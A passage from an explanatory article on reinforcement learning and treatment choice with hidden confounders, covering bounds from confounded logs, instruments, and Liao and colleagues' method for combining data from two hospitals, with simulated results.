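so r = 0.45. The same calculation works for machine 2. The best policy is therefore to ask each gambler which machine he wants and send him to the other one, which produces a win rate of 45%. The trial alone would suggest that the choice of machine doesn't matter, and the logs alone would suggest that no one can do better than 15%.

The gambler's inclination is useful here because it reveals something about the hidden confounder. A hospital could get similar information by asking doctors which drug they would choose before a computer assigns one at random. With two drugs, ordinary logs and an ordinary trial are enough to calculate how well each drug would work for the patients whose doctors prefer a given drug, if both cover the same kind of patient. With three drugs, the trial's average for one drug includes two groups whose separate results are unknown, the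 patients whose doctors would have chosen each of the other two, so the trial has to record the doctors' preferences.

Confounded logs can also shorten a trial, because they limit a drug's possible success rate even when the confounder is hidden, as in the postcode example. If 90% of patients took a drug and 20% of them recovered, its true recovery rate is between 18% and 28%. Once researchers have established that another drug cures more than 28%, they don't need to test this one. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes a method by Gong and Zhang that uses bounds from existing data to speed up a bandit learner in this way. How much time this saves depends on how narrow the bounds are, and the postcode example's range of 10% to 60% would rule out much less.

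In another experiment from the causal reinforcement learning survey, a hidden variable determines the best action in each round of a game, and the learner collects noisy clues about it as the round proceeds. A learner that tried to infer the variable from these clues scored 98.7 on average, compared with 74.7 for a standard learner that didn't. The experiment shows the value of remembering clues, but it doesn't test whether a method can correct confounded logs, because the learners chose their own actions.

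### Confounded logs from another domain

Sometimes the logs are confounded and come from a different setting than the one where the policy will be used. In this case, Liao and colleagues combine two data sources, neither of which would be enough alone.

Suppose a new clinic has to choose between drugs A and B before the result of a slow lab test arrives. The test shows whether the disease is mild or severe, and the drugs don't affect the result. A cures 90% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones, while B cures 60% of both. At another hospital, 80% of cases are mild, so A cures 80% of patients and is better than B. At the new clinic, only 20% are mild, so A would cure 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% and B is better.

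The first hospital can supply the cure rates for mild and severe cases. A second hospital has the same mix of cases as the clinic, but its cure rates are different because it provides different aftercare. The analyst therefore takes the cure rates from the first and the mix from the second:

g(t, x) = E₂[ h(W, t, x) | X = x ]

Here W is the test result, h gives the outcomes under each treatment as learned from the first hospital, and E₂ is an average over the second hospital's patients.

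Hidden confounding at the first hospital would distort h, so Liao and colleagues estimate h with instruments. A hidden variable may influence the treatment, W and the outcome, so they use one instrument that shifts the treatment and another that shifts W. Their method then considers all the functions that fit the data about equally well and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those functions. This accounts for sampling error and for treatments that were rare in the logs. Unlike Kallus and Zhou's method, it doesn't protect against confounding that the instruments fail to remove.

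The evidence is entirely simulated, with the true effects known and the instruments valid. The researchers compared the full method with versions that left out one part. These are the approximate errors in the estimated effects with up to 16,000 records per source:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Both sources, with instruments | 0.085 |
| First source only, with instruments | 0.24 |
| Both sources, without instruments | 0.30 |
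| All records pooled, with no adjustment | 0.31 |
| Second source only, with instruments | 0.37 |

The full method's error kept falling with more data, while the simpler methods' errors levelled off. But the full method needs a lot of data. With 250 records per source, its error was about 1.7, far above where the simpler methods ended up.

Liao and colleagues also simulated a problem with five successive decisions, each affecting the next situation. As the number of past sequences from each source rose from 1,000 to 32,000, the reward lost by the full method fell from 0.119 to 0.005. Pooling the records without adjustment lost about 0.44. Longer sequences hardly affected the full method but made the simpler methods worse, because their errors built up from one decision to the next.
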